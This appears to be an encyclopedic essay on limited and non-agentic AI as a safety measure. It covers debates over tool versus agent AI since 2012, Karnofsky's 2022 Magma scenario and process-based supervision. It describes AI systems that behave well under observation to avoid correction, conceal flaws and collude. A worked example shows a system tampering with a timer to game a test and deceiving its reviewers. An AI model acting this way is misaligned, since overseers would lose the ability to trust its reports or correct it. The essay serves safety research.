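# Limited and Non-Agentic AI as a Safety Measure, Before and After the Rise of AI Agents

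## Tool AI, agent AI and the dispute over them before 2022

Limited AI is an umbrella term for artificial intelligence systems that developers make less capable, less far-sighted or less free to act to reduce the danger they pose. Built-in limits come from training, which may leave a system without knowledge of some subject, for example, or make it respond only to immediate results. Limits on use restrict what a system may do, regardless of its internal workings, such as by keeping it off the internet or requiring a person to approve each action.

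In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, listed limited AI among the main measures a company could use if very powerful AI arrived soon. By then researchers had spent a decade debating its most drastic version, an AI that takes no actions at all.

### Why an agent might deceive its trainers

An AI agent, such as a self-driving car, pursues a goal by choosing and taking many actions in a row, with little human direction between them. A tool AI, such as a route planner on a phone, only supplies information or plans, and people decide whether to act on them.

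Many agents are trained with reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward. The system takes an action that changes its surroundings, such as a game, a simulator or a real machine, and a scoring rule returns a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the system to make actions that led to a high reward more likely. After many rounds, the system can carry out long sequences of actions in which only the last step is rewarded. Its programmers need to know how to score the task, but not how to do it. Supervised learning, by contrast, trains a system on a fixed set of examples labelled with the right answers.

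Training rewards behaviour, and trainers can only hope that the right aims come with it. A system that pursues what its trainers intended will score well, but so will one that pursues something else which happened to coincide with their intentions during training. Suppose a very capable system has such an unintended aim and can work out that its trainers would correct it or switch it off if they noticed. Behaving well under observation then serves that aim, because it keeps the system running until it can act more freely. The system needs no malice to behave this way, since almost any long-range aim is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and has more resources.

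The argument holds only if the system has an aim that reaches beyond its present task, understands its own situation, and will later have a chance to act. Removing agency looks like a remedy because it directly limits the system's chance to act. A system that only displays text cannot move money or copy itself to another computer. Optimists about tool AI believed that it would also have no aim beyond its present task, and most of the dispute was about whether they were right.

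### Karnofsky's proposal of 2012

In 2012 Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. The institute hoped to develop the theory of a "Friendly" AI, an agent whose goals would match human interests so well that people could safely release it. Karnofsky (2012) thought this reckless. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct course. He also complained that the institute had ignored a safer alternative, which he and the investor Jaan Tallinn had already discussed in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) and in the exchange that followed.

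His example was Google Maps. The program considers possible routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and shows the best one. The user can change the settings, print the route or ignore it. Nothing in the program works to bring about any state of the world, so it has no reason to trick anyone. Karnofsky generalised this into a scheme of two steps:

1. Calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D.
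2. In a tool, summarise the calculation for the user: what A is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions score well. In an agent, execute A.

The first step is the same for a tool and an agent. Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can separate it from the second, they can make the program display its result instead of acting on it, and that nearly all existing software allows this. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have listed its candidate answers with a score beside each. He suspected, though without much confidence, that intelligence itself consists of listing options and scoring them before doing anything. To the objection that a planner must act to gather data, he replied that it could work from existing data and recommend further collection in its report, or choose from a short list of actions known to be harmless. A very capable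 tool might help people work out how to build a safe agent.

Karnofsky's description of a tool combines two claims. The first is that the system has no "execute" step, which limits how it is used. The second is that it has no motivations at all, which concerns what it is like inside. Removing the "execute" step does not establish the second claim, since a system with its own aims could also be restricted to displaying results. Karnofsky saw the difference and insisted that he did not mean a hostile mind locked in a box, but he supported the second claim mainly by analogy with the software of his day.

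The replies contained three kinds of objection, which recur in later debates about limited AI. The safety objection is that limits do not make AI safe, the capability objection is that they make it less capable, and the adoption objection is that others will not accept them, however well they work. Better design might meet the safety objection, and measurement can show how much capability is lost, but only law, agreement or a change in incentives can do much about adoption.

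### The safety objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied the same year. He argued that the institute had not been negligent in passing over tool AI, because AI experts had proposed many different "obvious" solutions and leading figures in the field had not settled on that one. He added that building a safe tool would take much the same skills as building a Friendly agent. His argument about safety was roughly as follows.

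1. No planner can check every possible action. Even a route finder takes shortcuts, so the answer depends on the method of search as well as on P. With Rubik's Cube, anyone can verify a solution exactly, and still it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer.
2. A planner that improves on human plans must therefore do original research and write its own programs, which takes it a long way from a route finder.
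3. People cannot check the resulting plans by reading them. A chess computer's reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions. If the tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can tell by inspection that the protein will fold as promised.
4. So the tool has to explain itself, and explanation requires a target of its own, such as bringing the user's beliefs closer to the facts. A program that chooses its words by their predicted effect on someone's beliefs is already steering a person.
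5. Simple targets for explanation go wrong. Yudkowsky borrowed a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The tool answers that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and dies at once, so the disease is gone, the cost is nil and the forecast was accurate. If the programmers reward good outcomes in place of accuracy, a useful falsehood scores well.

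Yudkowsky concluded that a tool needs its goals specified as exactly as an agent does, and that the phrase "just make suggestions" is not a design. Karnofsky answered that programmers had often made opaque software usable by building good interfaces for it. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was far too simple for that comparison. The first three steps of his argument have held up well. His conclusion depends on the fourth, which in turn depends on how the tool scores its output.

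Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) argued this point most forcefully. The best plan for a large goal will look like a list of small technical acts (fund this laboratory, send that email), so people will judge it almost entirely by the tool's summary. If the programmers define a good summary as one that people will later agree was good, a plan to kill everyone, labelled "cure all humans", may rank highest. Armstrong added that a plan that people would abandon halfway achieves little, so the search favours plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. He judged tools slightly safer than free agents, "but not by much".

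In *Superintelligence 16* (2014), Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on these questions, described a way to avoid the problem. Suppose the aim is to make paperclips. A tool could search for the message that would lead to the most paperclips once people had read it, which would favour persuasive messages. Or it could search for the plan that would yield the most paperclips if people carried it out. A monstrous plan might still rank first in the second search, but disguising it would not improve its ranking, so people could see what it was and reject it. Armstrong's argument applies to the first design and is much weaker against the second, although Grace conceded that users might still miss something perverse in an honest set of instructions. Her solution assumes that programmers can choose what the system optimises, but training that rewards whatever answers people like also rewards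 persuasion.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about what he called oracles, which LessWrong's *Oracle AI* defines as superintelligent systems that only answer questions and cannot otherwise act in the world. In an early mailing-list message, *Passive AI*, he argued that a wise user could use the first questions to make the later steps safer, and that it might be easier to persuade people to do this than to persuade them to build a friendly world-changing agent. According to Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), his book *Superintelligence* (2014) allows that an oracle might be either a tool without goals or a goal-driven agent that can act only by answering, and that even an oracle with the wrong goals could be useful.

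He had several worries all the same:

- As an oracle learns more about the world, its understanding of "staying inside the box" may change.
- It might steer its users towards easy questions.
- A world that the oracle has simplified or brought under control is easier to predict, so a drive for accuracy can turn into a drive for control.
- An oracle that works perfectly gives great power to whoever owns it.

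He added that a tool with a strong enough search for solutions can turn up dangerous plans whether or not anyone gave it a goal. Readers of Grace's notes later connected this with a point from research on learned optimisation, that a training process can itself find an agent whose goals may not match the ones the process was selecting for.

These critics left open the possibility that removing agency improves safety. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) considered oracles possibly safer than unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. A comment apparently by Yudkowsky under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* also does not rule out some difference in safety. The objection is therefore close to decisive against tool AI as a guarantee of safety, but much weaker against tool AI as one imperfect precaution among several.

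### The capability objection

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a long essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern revised over several years, makes the fullest case against tool AI on the other two grounds. Gwern thought the economic argument for agents was already familiar and put more weight on a second, that agents are better at learning and inference as well as at acting.

Gwern begins with a short proof that an agent's best available score is at least as high as a tool's. An agent can choose only to report, so its possible behaviours include all of the tool's as well as others. Its best score is therefore higher whenever taking action helps, and equal to the tool's when action is useless.

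This argument is mathematically sound, but it compares the best members of each set, and training does not always find them. Gwern states that it holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough horizon to make exploring worthwhile. The bigger set is also harder to search on a fixed budget.

The proof also assumes, without saying so, that the score measures what people want. Suppose a trading program is scored on the profit it books each day. The larger set A includes ways of booking profit that would ruin the firm next month, and the agent with the highest score may be one that uses them. A tool with the same faulty score would recommend the same trades, but a person could refuse them. The proof therefore concerns only capability, not safety. It also allows for agents and tools to score equally, as Gwern admits, so most of the essay presents evidence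 that acting improves learning.

A learner that can choose its own examples can need far fewer of them. A simple case is finding the cut-off point on a line that separates two classes. If examples are drawn at random, the number required grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated error. If the learner always requests the label of the most uncertain point, halving the uncertain stretch each time, the number grows with the logarithm of 1/ε. For an error of 1%, random sampling needs on the order of 100 examples, compared with about seven when the learner chooses.

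In robotics, a data set of random arm movements will contain almost no successful grips, so a system confined to that data has little to learn from. A system that can make its best attempt, look at the result and try again makes progress. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Gwern also argues that learning only from expert records can make tools less safe. Experts avoid the worst blunders, so their records don't include them, and a system that has studied only those records can fail badly outside routine cases.

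But Gwern uses the word "action" broadly, to include a neural network attending to one part of a picture more than another, or an algorithm adjusting its own learning rate. Karnofsky could have accepted all of that, since the finished system still only displays an answer. Even AlphaGo acted only inside a simulated game, and the resulting program could advise a human player. The examples show that confining *training* to a fixed set of data hurts performance, but they provide much less evidence about the drawbacks of confining a trained system to giving advice.

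A developer could combine the two by letting a system practise freely in simulation and then using it only as an adviser. This would keep most of the capability, but it would weaken Karnofsky's assurance that the adviser has no aims, because training a system for results might give it aims.

### The adoption objection

Gwern's economic argument starts from a rule in computing called Amdahl's law: as engineers speed up one part of a process, the parts they leave alone come to dominate the total time. If human review takes a share h of the original time and a machine does the rest s times faster than before, then

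overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

When review takes half the time, h is 0.5, and the speed-up can never exceed 2 however fast the machine becomes. Take a job that needs an hour of computation and an hour of review:

| Computation faster by a factor of | Total time with review | Overall speed-up | Further speed-up from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 minutes | 1 | 2 times |
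| 10 | 66 minutes | 1.8 | 11 times |
| 100 | 60.6 minutes | 1.98 | 101 times |

The last column matters most for the dispute, because the better the AI gets, the more its owner gains by removing the human reviewer. Gwern's clearest case is high-frequency trading, where a firm that made its program wait for human approval would lose to every rival that did not.

These figures apply to work in which each step must wait for the one before. When many jobs run in parallel, a firm can hire more reviewers or have them check samples. Grace's notes include a similar distinction between a daily check-in, which would cause little delay, and approval of every internal decision, which could be prohibitively slow. The strength of the pressure depends on how often the rules require human review.

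Human review can also make results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later the machine did most of the playing and its human partner picked among its suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, wins increasingly came from mistakes by the opposing human, some as trivial as a mouse slip. But chess has fixed rules and no catastrophic outcomes, so a reviewer whose job is to stop rare disasters might still be worth having, even if they introduce ordinary errors.

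Others had noticed the same drift in 2012. Yudkowsky pointed out that most software already acts without human approval, as when a computer reallocates memory or a car adjusts its fuel mix. A system administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described writing scripts that answered a question, then letting them act with as little human input as possible once their answers were reliable. Several commenters on a second thread, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, assumed that somebody would build agents regardless of what cautious people decided.

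Karnofsky had expected this objection. He wrote that anyone who unleashed an agent to win a race would already be ignoring ordinary prudence, and would be unlikely to apply a theory of Friendliness that slowed the project down. He thought the sensible response was security measures to prevent people from launching unsafe agents. This is an effective answer to the Singularity Institute, whose own plan had the same weakness, but it also concedes that people won't adopt a safe design just because it is safe, and that someone has to enforce its use. One of Grace's readers asked whether there was any better solution than a treaty against moving from tools to agents. One reply doubted that people would be so slow and scarce compared with early human-level AI, and added that the world might rely on tools for only about ten years. Another proposed building tool AIs solely to keep more general systems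 safe.

### Bounded services and text predictors

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, disputed the economic forecast. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* questioned whether advanced AI would arrive as a single general system. Drexler expected a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task with bounded time and resources. One service might translate, another might design circuits, and others might develop new services. Together they could match or exceed human ability in every area and speed up AI research, without any single agent that improves itself. Drexler accepted reinforcement learning as a way to build these services. Gwern summarises the report as arguing that narrow tools win in the marketplace despite the advantages of agency.

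If Drexler was right, the adoption objection fails, because the safer arrangement is also the profitable one. His case is more doubtful where services must be combined into larger pieces of work. If people combine them, human work limits the speed of the whole process, as Amdahl's law describes. The more services there are, the more a customer would pay for a system that coordinates them without human help.

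GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, closely fitted Karnofsky's description of a tool. It had learned to predict the next words in a large, fixed body of text, and it took no actions. Yet Gwern, who had thought it mostly theoretical that a tool might contain something like an agent, found that GPT-3 could imitate agents remarkably well. People with goals wrote much of its training text, and to predict their next words a model has to capture how someone with a goal proceeds. Decision Transformer, a research system from 2021, used this directly. It learned to predict records of actions and rewards, and when users specified a high reward, it produced actions suited to earning one.

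This bears on both claims in Karnofsky's scheme. If programmers can separate calculation from execution, they can also put execution back, and with a text predictor this takes only a short program that runs the model's output as commands. Training on prediction alone also does not guarantee a system without goal-directed behaviour inside it. Gwern's observation does not show that GPT-3 had a lasting aim, since a model can play a schemer for a page of text without having one. But it does suggest that non-agentic AI, meaning AI built to predict or explain without pursuing goals of its own, takes deliberate design, which the Scientist AI proposal of 2025 set out to provide.

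## What the 2022 plans proposed: limited AI systems

In 2012 Karnofsky had argued that tool AI, a system confined to giving advice, would have no motivations. In August 2022 he made a weaker claim. He assumed that ordinary training would give a very capable system aims that nobody intended, and he suggested training some systems to be limited as one way a company could address this with methods that could already be foreseen.

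### The Magma scenario

*How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) is what Karnofsky called a nearcast, an answer to a strategic question that assumes the key events happen very soon, in a world much like today's. A nearcast is easier to picture in detail than a forecast, and it covers the case where people would have the least time to prepare. Karnofsky expected any nearcast to look silly in some ways later, and he thought the real transition would probably be less abrupt than the one he described.

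His scenario concerns Magma, a fictional company whose name he took from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Magma has good reason to think that it can build transformative AI within a year, by which Karnofsky meant systems that could together automate scientific and technological progress. It lets a system attempt a very wide range of tasks while people approve or disapprove of what it does. Magma can spend between six months and two years on extra safety measures before a rival is likely to deploy something similar.

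Karnofsky assumed that, without special care, this method would produce systems that try to take control from humanity. Penalising bad behaviour might only teach them to wait for a better chance. Magma therefore faces an "action risk", the chance that its own systems cause a catastrophe. If it holds back, it faces an "inaction risk", the chance that a less careful developer causes one.

A harmless but useless system would remove the action risk without reducing the inaction risk. Magma needs systems that are safe enough to use and capable enough to help, for example by securing the world's computers against hostile AI. Every limit Karnofsky proposed has to meet both requirements.

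### One tool among several

Karnofsky included limited AI in a short list of "key tools". Another tool was reading a system's internal state to find out what it is aiming at, and altering that state where necessary. He also proposed AI checks and balances, in which Magma would use various AI systems to examine one another's work and report deception. Finally, he wanted the company to ensure that its supervisors remained able to judge whatever its systems produced.

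In December 2022 he gave a plainer account in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. It borrows an analogy from Cotra in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are honest, some only want to please, and some plan to steal the fortune, and the child cannot tell which is which. Reading an AI's internal states would be like giving the child the power to read minds. Checks and balances would be like having the applicants assess one another. Limited AI would be like restricting the new manager's authority or knowledge in a way that still lets them run the company.

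Karnofsky centred Magma's approach on checks and balances, and one use of limited systems was to provide some of the checks. So even in 2022, limited AI had mainly a supporting role. He thought it conceivable, but not very likely, that limited systems would be enough for everything Magma needed. If they were, the company would be in good shape almost regardless of its other problems.

The tools also depend on one another. A company that trains a system to be short-sighted can't tell from its behavior whether the training worked, because a far-sighted system waiting for a later opportunity would behave the same way. Reading the system's internal state might reveal the difference, but in 2022 researchers could decode only parts of AI systems, or the whole of very small ones.

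### Limits on knowledge and skill

A system has situational awareness if it can recognise that it is an AI and tell whether it is being trained, tested or used for real. Scheming, which means behaving well to conceal hidden aims, depends on this awareness. A system without it cannot save its bad behaviour for real use, so its test results better predict how it will act later.

Karnofsky suggested giving such systems narrow problems, like working out what goes on inside another AI. This example also shows how the limit might fail, because a system that analyses trained neural networks learns a lot about what they are and how people shape them. It may then need only one more inference to recognise that it is a trained neural network too.

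Developers might try to keep a system ignorant by leaving certain kinds of information out of its training. Karnofsky also suggested that Magma could randomly omit different facts from different systems, or disable random parts of them. This would make it harder for the systems to coordinate on a deception, because none could be sure what information the others had.

Because facts are connected, the better a system is at research, the better it will be at reconstructing what its trainers left out. The documents people give it for a task may also contain the missing information. Keeping a system ignorant therefore also requires controlling what it can look up once it is in use.

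A narrow system can lack skills as well as facts. In the Cold Takes post, Karnofsky imagined a system that can help with alignment research, meaning research on giving AI the aims its developers intend, but does not understand human psychology and so cannot manipulate people. This inability would make the system much less dangerous even if its aims were wrong. Such a gap in understanding is harder to achieve with language models, because they learn from text written by people, much of it about what other people think and want. Even if a developer removed psychology textbooks, the training text would still include novels, arguments and sales pitches.

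### Limits on aims

Karnofsky described myopic AI systems, which want a good result immediately and don't care what happens days or even hours later. Such a system might still try to gain power over the next few hours, but he considered it safer because it would not spend months earning its supervisors' trust in order to gain power later.

A few hours may be long enough for a fast system to do serious damage, and the damage can outlast the motive. It is also unclear that rewarding only immediate results produces a system that cares only about immediate results. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, an essay that grew out of a long exchange with Karnofsky, explains how training might fail to do so:

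1. Reviewers judge a proposed step partly by what they expect it to lead to.
2. A system that is good at anticipating their verdicts will therefore form expectations about the future.
3. In ordinary circumstances, a system that cares about those future results will tend to propose steps that reviewers like. Training then strengthens the long-range aim along with the good proposals.
4. Training would correct a system that gave up reward now for the sake of something later. But the occasion for such a sacrifice may never come up until the system has a real chance to seize control, and by then the correction is too late.

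This argument shows only that short-range rewards do not rule out long-range aims, not that such aims are likely. The essay did consider them probable in the kind of system it predicted, one that learns by reinforcement and plans with a model of the world. It also warned that the conclusion might not apply to language models.

Karnofsky's December list also included "unambitious" systems, whose aims are unintended but easy to satisfy. For example, one system might aim for a score of at least 90 out of 100 on its current answer, while another aims for the highest possible total score across all future answers. Both may behave oddly, but only the second gains from having more computers, more time and fewer people able to interfere. Karnofsky named no training method that would produce unambitious systems. If trainers cannot choose a system's aims, they also have little control over how ambitious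 those aims are, so this item is closer to a hope about how training will turn out. In a later nearcast, *Success without dignity*, he considered it an open question whether sufficiently capable systems naturally form ambitious goals.

Most of these limits are more convincing when combined. Myopia does little to stop a system that can cause a disaster within an hour, but causing one would be much harder for a myopic system that also lacks any knowledge of computer security.

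### Process-based training

Process-based training had the most detailed account of how it would work of all the limits. Karnofsky linked it to the work of Ought, a research organisation that had set out the idea in April 2022. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts it with outcome-based training, which rewards a system for its results regardless of how it achieves them.

MuZero, a program that taught itself to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level, is an example of the outcome-based approach. It has a component that looks like a model of the game, but training adjusts all its components together to win more reward, so this component need not represent the game in a way a person could interpret.

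Ought used the James Webb Space Telescope to illustrate the alternative. Engineers trusted the telescope because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. They could not launch hundreds of telescopes and keep the design that did best. Ought wanted people to be able to trust AI on the same basis. It proposed breaking long tasks into short steps that each make sense alone, then training a system on human demonstrations or judgements of each step. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system might clarify the question, search for studies, check each one's subjects, methods and risk of bias, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest.

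Ought claimed that the method works for tasks whose outcomes arrive too late to learn from, such as predicting the effects of a policy over 30 years. It also claimed that the method leaves no measure of outcomes for a system to game.

Karnofsky's version asks less of the system's reasoning. Magma would set tasks of the form "produce a plan to accomplish X that looks good to humans", then reward the system according to whether people approved of the plan. How well the plan later worked would have little or no influence on the reward. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* spells out one way of doing this over a long project:

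1. The system thinks inside a closed environment. It may have a stored copy of the internet, but it cannot contact anyone or send anything out.
2. It proposes a step, such as an email, a computer command or a job for a person.
3. In a small fraction of cases, reviewers pause the project and judge the proposal without carrying it out.
4. The training algorithm uses that judgement to adjust only the thinking that the system has done since its previous step.
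5. In all other cases a person or a simple script carries out the step, and the system moves on to the next.

Training still counts as process-based in Karnofsky's sense if the system thinks for five hours in a way nobody can follow and then proposes an email, as long as it had no contact with the outside world during those hours. Ought's version, by contrast, tries to keep the opaque part of the work small.

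The procedure protects against behaviour gradually getting worse. A system trained on outcomes might overstep in a small way, such as by acquiring a password it does not need, and do slightly better as a result. Training would then reinforce that behaviour, and the system might overstep further. Under this procedure, events in the outside world never affect the reward, so training cannot reinforce an action for having proved useful.

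A system trained like this can still be an AI agent, because in the fifth step it repeatedly acts on the world with little human direction. Process-based training is a built-in limit on which behaviour earns reward, and a developer can combine it with a lot of freedom to act or very little.

*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* grants that the method prevents the gradual slide, but treats sudden betrayal as a separate and harder problem. A system might never seek power during training, then do so when it first sees a real chance. Karnofsky replied that this seemed noticeably less likely than the gradual slide. The two sides disagreed about how much of the total danger comes from each problem, and neither had an experiment to settle it.

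### A worked example

Karnofsky worried, among other things, that an AI might write code that secretly interferes with the tests to make its performance look better than it is. Suppose Magma asks a system to speed up a slow program, and the system comes up with three plans. The honest plan removes repeated calculations. The tampering plan alters the timer. The opaque plan reorganises the whole program in a brilliant way that no reviewer can follow. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 100.

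| Plan | Measured outcome | Reviewers' approval | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Tampering | 98 | 10 | 0 |
| Opaque | 90 | 40 | 90 |

Outcome-based training selects the tampering plan because its measured outcome, 98, is the highest. Magma gets no real improvement and has rewarded the system for deceiving it. Process-based training selects the honest plan because it has the highest approval. The program improves by 70 points, and the system does not learn that tampering can be rewarded.

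Compared with an ideal in which Magma can measure the real improvement, process-based training gives up the 20 points by which the opaque plan would have beaten the honest one. If the timer were impossible to alter, the tampering plan would score 0 and outcome-based training would select the opaque plan. So the case for process-based training is stronger the harder it is to measure outcomes reliably.

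Ought expected most real systems to fall somewhere between the two methods. Let *w* be the weight that training gives to the measured outcome, so that

score = *w* × outcome + (1 − *w*) × approval.

With these numbers, the honest plan wins when *w* is below about 0.67. Between 0.67 and 0.79 the opaque plan wins, and Magma recovers the lost 20 points. Above 0.79 the tampering plan wins. At a weight of 0.7, for example, the honest, tampering and opaque plans score 73, 71.6 and 75. At 0.8 they score 72, 80.4 and 80. A developer who keeps raising the weight to improve performance will see real gains at first, but won't be able to tell from the measured scores when the gains become false.

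A system can also win approval by deceiving its reviewers. Suppose it describes its tampering as a routine recalibration of the timer. Reviewers who recognize the tampering give the plan 10, and those who believe the description give it 90. If the description fools a share *p* of them, average approval is 10 + 80*p*, which exceeds the honest plan's 80 when *p* is above 0.875. Competent reviewers will not misjudge a plan about a timer that often, but they might misjudge one in a field where the system knows far more than they do.

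Karnofsky replied that a person reading a plan and registering approval is a relatively simple process, and easier to protect than everything in the world that could affect an outcome. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* largely accepts this. It predicts that explanations would become more elaborate and gradually turn into manipulation, or even disinformation where reviewers cannot check the facts. But manipulating a reviewer into giving a high mark is much less harmful than manipulating one into helping the system escape.

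*The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it*, a talk that drew heavily on Karnofsky's scenario, uses "outcome-based" for training that rewards answers people like, though others called this kind of training process-based. Its safer alternative is imitation, in which people write good answers and the system learns to produce similar ones. A system rewarded for approval gains by lying whenever a lie would please the reviewer, but a system that copies honest people does not. In December, Karnofsky similarly contrasted writing the code that a particular person would write with writing whatever code achieves a goal.

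### How much performance the limit costs

In the example, the reviewers fail to understand one plan. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* argues that the loss would be far greater in long projects.

A reviewer who looks at a single step lacks the context the system has built up. Suppose a system designing an aeroplane proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. This may be the right question or a waste of time. To reward good proposals reliably, the reviewer has to distinguish a useful question from a thousand similar ones that would not advance the design, which may require repeating much of the project.

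Steps that gather information are also hard to evaluate. A system might propose buying a $225 document on laser safety because it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. The reviewer can judge whether a person would be unsure, but cannot tell whether the system is. Training will therefore favour requests that look informative over those that would fill real gaps in the system's knowledge.

Some good moves also have no explanation that people can follow in advance. The essay's example is move 37, a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo. A method that rewards only what reviewers already recognise as good will tend to lose such moves.

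The author concluded that the limits could reduce performance so much that such a system would achieve nothing important. The examples do not support so strong a conclusion. Reviewers can use other AI systems to help them, and a developer can spend more on each review. Many useful jobs, such as checking code for security flaws, can also be split into pieces that a reviewer can judge without much context. The author acknowledged that the limits might not reduce performance, and might even improve it, for the AI systems of the time, which were not very good at working things out for themselves. Later experiments, some called MONA, measured the effect on performance in small cases.

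### Advice against unnecessary autonomy

Karnofsky's list of limited systems covers what a system does or doesn't acquire in training. His advice on how much freedom to give a system is in a separate section on preventing exploits, where he discusses hacking and the manipulation of staff.

There, Karnofsky advised Magma to avoid giving its systems "unnecessary or dangerous amounts of autonomy". As the systems became highly capable, the company should ask one for a legible guide to developing a technology, rather than have it do everything needed to develop and manufacture that technology. People should then evaluate the guide by their own reasoning, with help from other AI systems. He also thought it might make sense to keep systems in training off the internet.

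To see what he meant by "legible", suppose Magma wants a solar panel that is twice as cost-effective as the best available. One system might produce code that nobody can read and detailed instructions for factory workers, with no assurance except that its instructions have worked before. A legible answer would explain the engineering principles well enough for a team of people to work out the rest of the process themselves.

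This is close to the tool AI of 2012, except that the advice applied even to a system with bad motivations. A system that only writes guides has fewer chances to act on those motivations, and people have time to notice if something is wrong.

Yudkowsky's old objection still applies, since people may be unable to see what is wrong with a plan. Requiring plans to be legible partly answers this, because reviewers can then reject a plan they do not understand. But rejecting such plans has the same drawback as in the worked example, where the best plan is the one reviewers do not understand.

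Limits on use are easier to check than built-in limits, but they are also easier to remove. A company can check whether a system has internet access, but it cannot easily check whether the system is myopic. If a customer asks for more automation, the company can drop a limit on use in an afternoon, while changing a built-in limit usually requires more training.

### What limited systems were for

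Karnofsky hoped that limited AI systems could do enough useful work to make more powerful ones safe. He did not expect the world to rely on limited systems permanently. Their most important job would be alignment research, including research on how to keep AI safe without the limits. They might also find and repair security holes that a hostile AI could exploit, or produce demonstrations of danger that would persuade other developers to slow down.

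A narrow reward might help in security work, for example. A system with hidden aims could find a security flaw and conceal it until the flaw became useful. A system rewarded only for reporting flaws has a stronger incentive to report each one. In the Cold Takes post, Karnofsky suggested training several such systems and rewarding each mainly for reporting flaws the others had missed, so none could count on the others to stay silent.

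Myopia might be useful in a reviewer for a similar reason. Suppose a powerful system proposes a plan that would put AI in control, and its reviewers can predict that the new regime would reward them for saying nothing. A myopic reviewer gives no weight to a later reward. But its limits might also prevent it from understanding the plan, and Karnofsky noted that the more powerful system could exploit this.

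One serious objection was that no limited system could do the most valuable of these jobs. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Karnofsky reported that Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the former Singularity Institute), believed there were deep reasons why training an AI to do research that makes a real difference, including alignment research, would be dangerous. If Soares is right, limiting an AI enough to make it safe would also leave it unable to solve Magma's problem.

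Karnofsky found this plausible but did not accept it as the likely default. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* mostly agreed with him about a system that learns almost entirely by imitating human writing. Such a system would plan only as people typically do, and few people plan to overthrow humanity. The paper expressed doubt, however, that imitation could produce transformative AI. The disagreement is about whether some level of research ability is high enough to help and low enough to be safe, which depends on the job. Finding security flaws probably requires much less independent planning than discovering a new theory of alignment.

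### Combining limited systems

If one limited system is too weak, a developer can combine many. Karnofsky described a slow system that considers hundreds of possibilities for every line of code, and a fast one that learns to imitate the slow one's choices. Other systems could summarise the results and divide up the work. The combined system might be much more powerful than any of its parts and, as Karnofsky pointed out, more dangerous.

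The danger can return even if a developer has tested each system separately, because a team of systems may have abilities or aims that none of its members has. For example, if a coordinating program divides a year-long project into one-hour tasks, every worker may be myopic while the project as a whole follows a year-long plan. Similarly, a system that understands software and another that understands people can together write a message that tricks an employee into giving up a password.

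Another risk remains even if the team stays safe, because systems that can do large amounts of alignment research could probably also do a lot of research on making AI bigger and more capable. Karnofsky concluded that the leading developers would therefore also have to use such systems on safety first, and hold back more powerful ones until they could make those safe too.

### The forecast of December 2022

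Karnofsky guessed that developers would eventually be able to build very powerful AI whose limits made it relatively safe. But he also guessed that in a competitive world, systems without such limits would "at least eventually" be more powerful, versatile and useful. Much would then depend on how much caution there was, which he thought very hard to predict.

Ought had described the pressure in more detail. A team might begin with a system made of separate, understandable parts, then adjust every part to improve one measure of overall performance. Performance rises, but the parts gradually lose their separate meanings. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing, where systems trained as a whole replaced more structured ones. Ought added that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process, and that their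 researchers tended to prefer training on outcomes even where it worked less well.

Ought was more hopeful than this history suggests. It thought process-based methods could win customers for tasks whose outcomes nobody can measure in time, and that new laws or norms might favour systems people can understand. Its researchers expected the world to be in good shape if most systems were largely process-based, with small amounts of training on outcomes, when transformative AI arrived.

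How long a company can keep its AI systems limited depends on its lead over competitors. *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it* describes Magma as having some slack, which it can use for less capable models, weaker but safer training methods, or tasks that are easier to oversee. Suppose an unlimited system would finish an important security project in four months and a limited one would take twelve. A company with a two-year lead could accept the eight-month delay, but a company with a six-month lead or none could not. The scenario gives Magma a lead of at least six months, so it does not cover companies with little or no lead, for which limits are hardest to keep.

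When Karnofsky wrote *Success without dignity*, the forecast had not yet come true. The most capable models had learned mostly by predicting text, with very little reinforcement learning, and training on the outcomes of long tasks was still unwieldy. Karnofsky considered this a fairly favourable starting point but guessed that the situation would get worse as developers trained models more on outcomes.

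## The spread of commercial AI agents, 2023 to 2026

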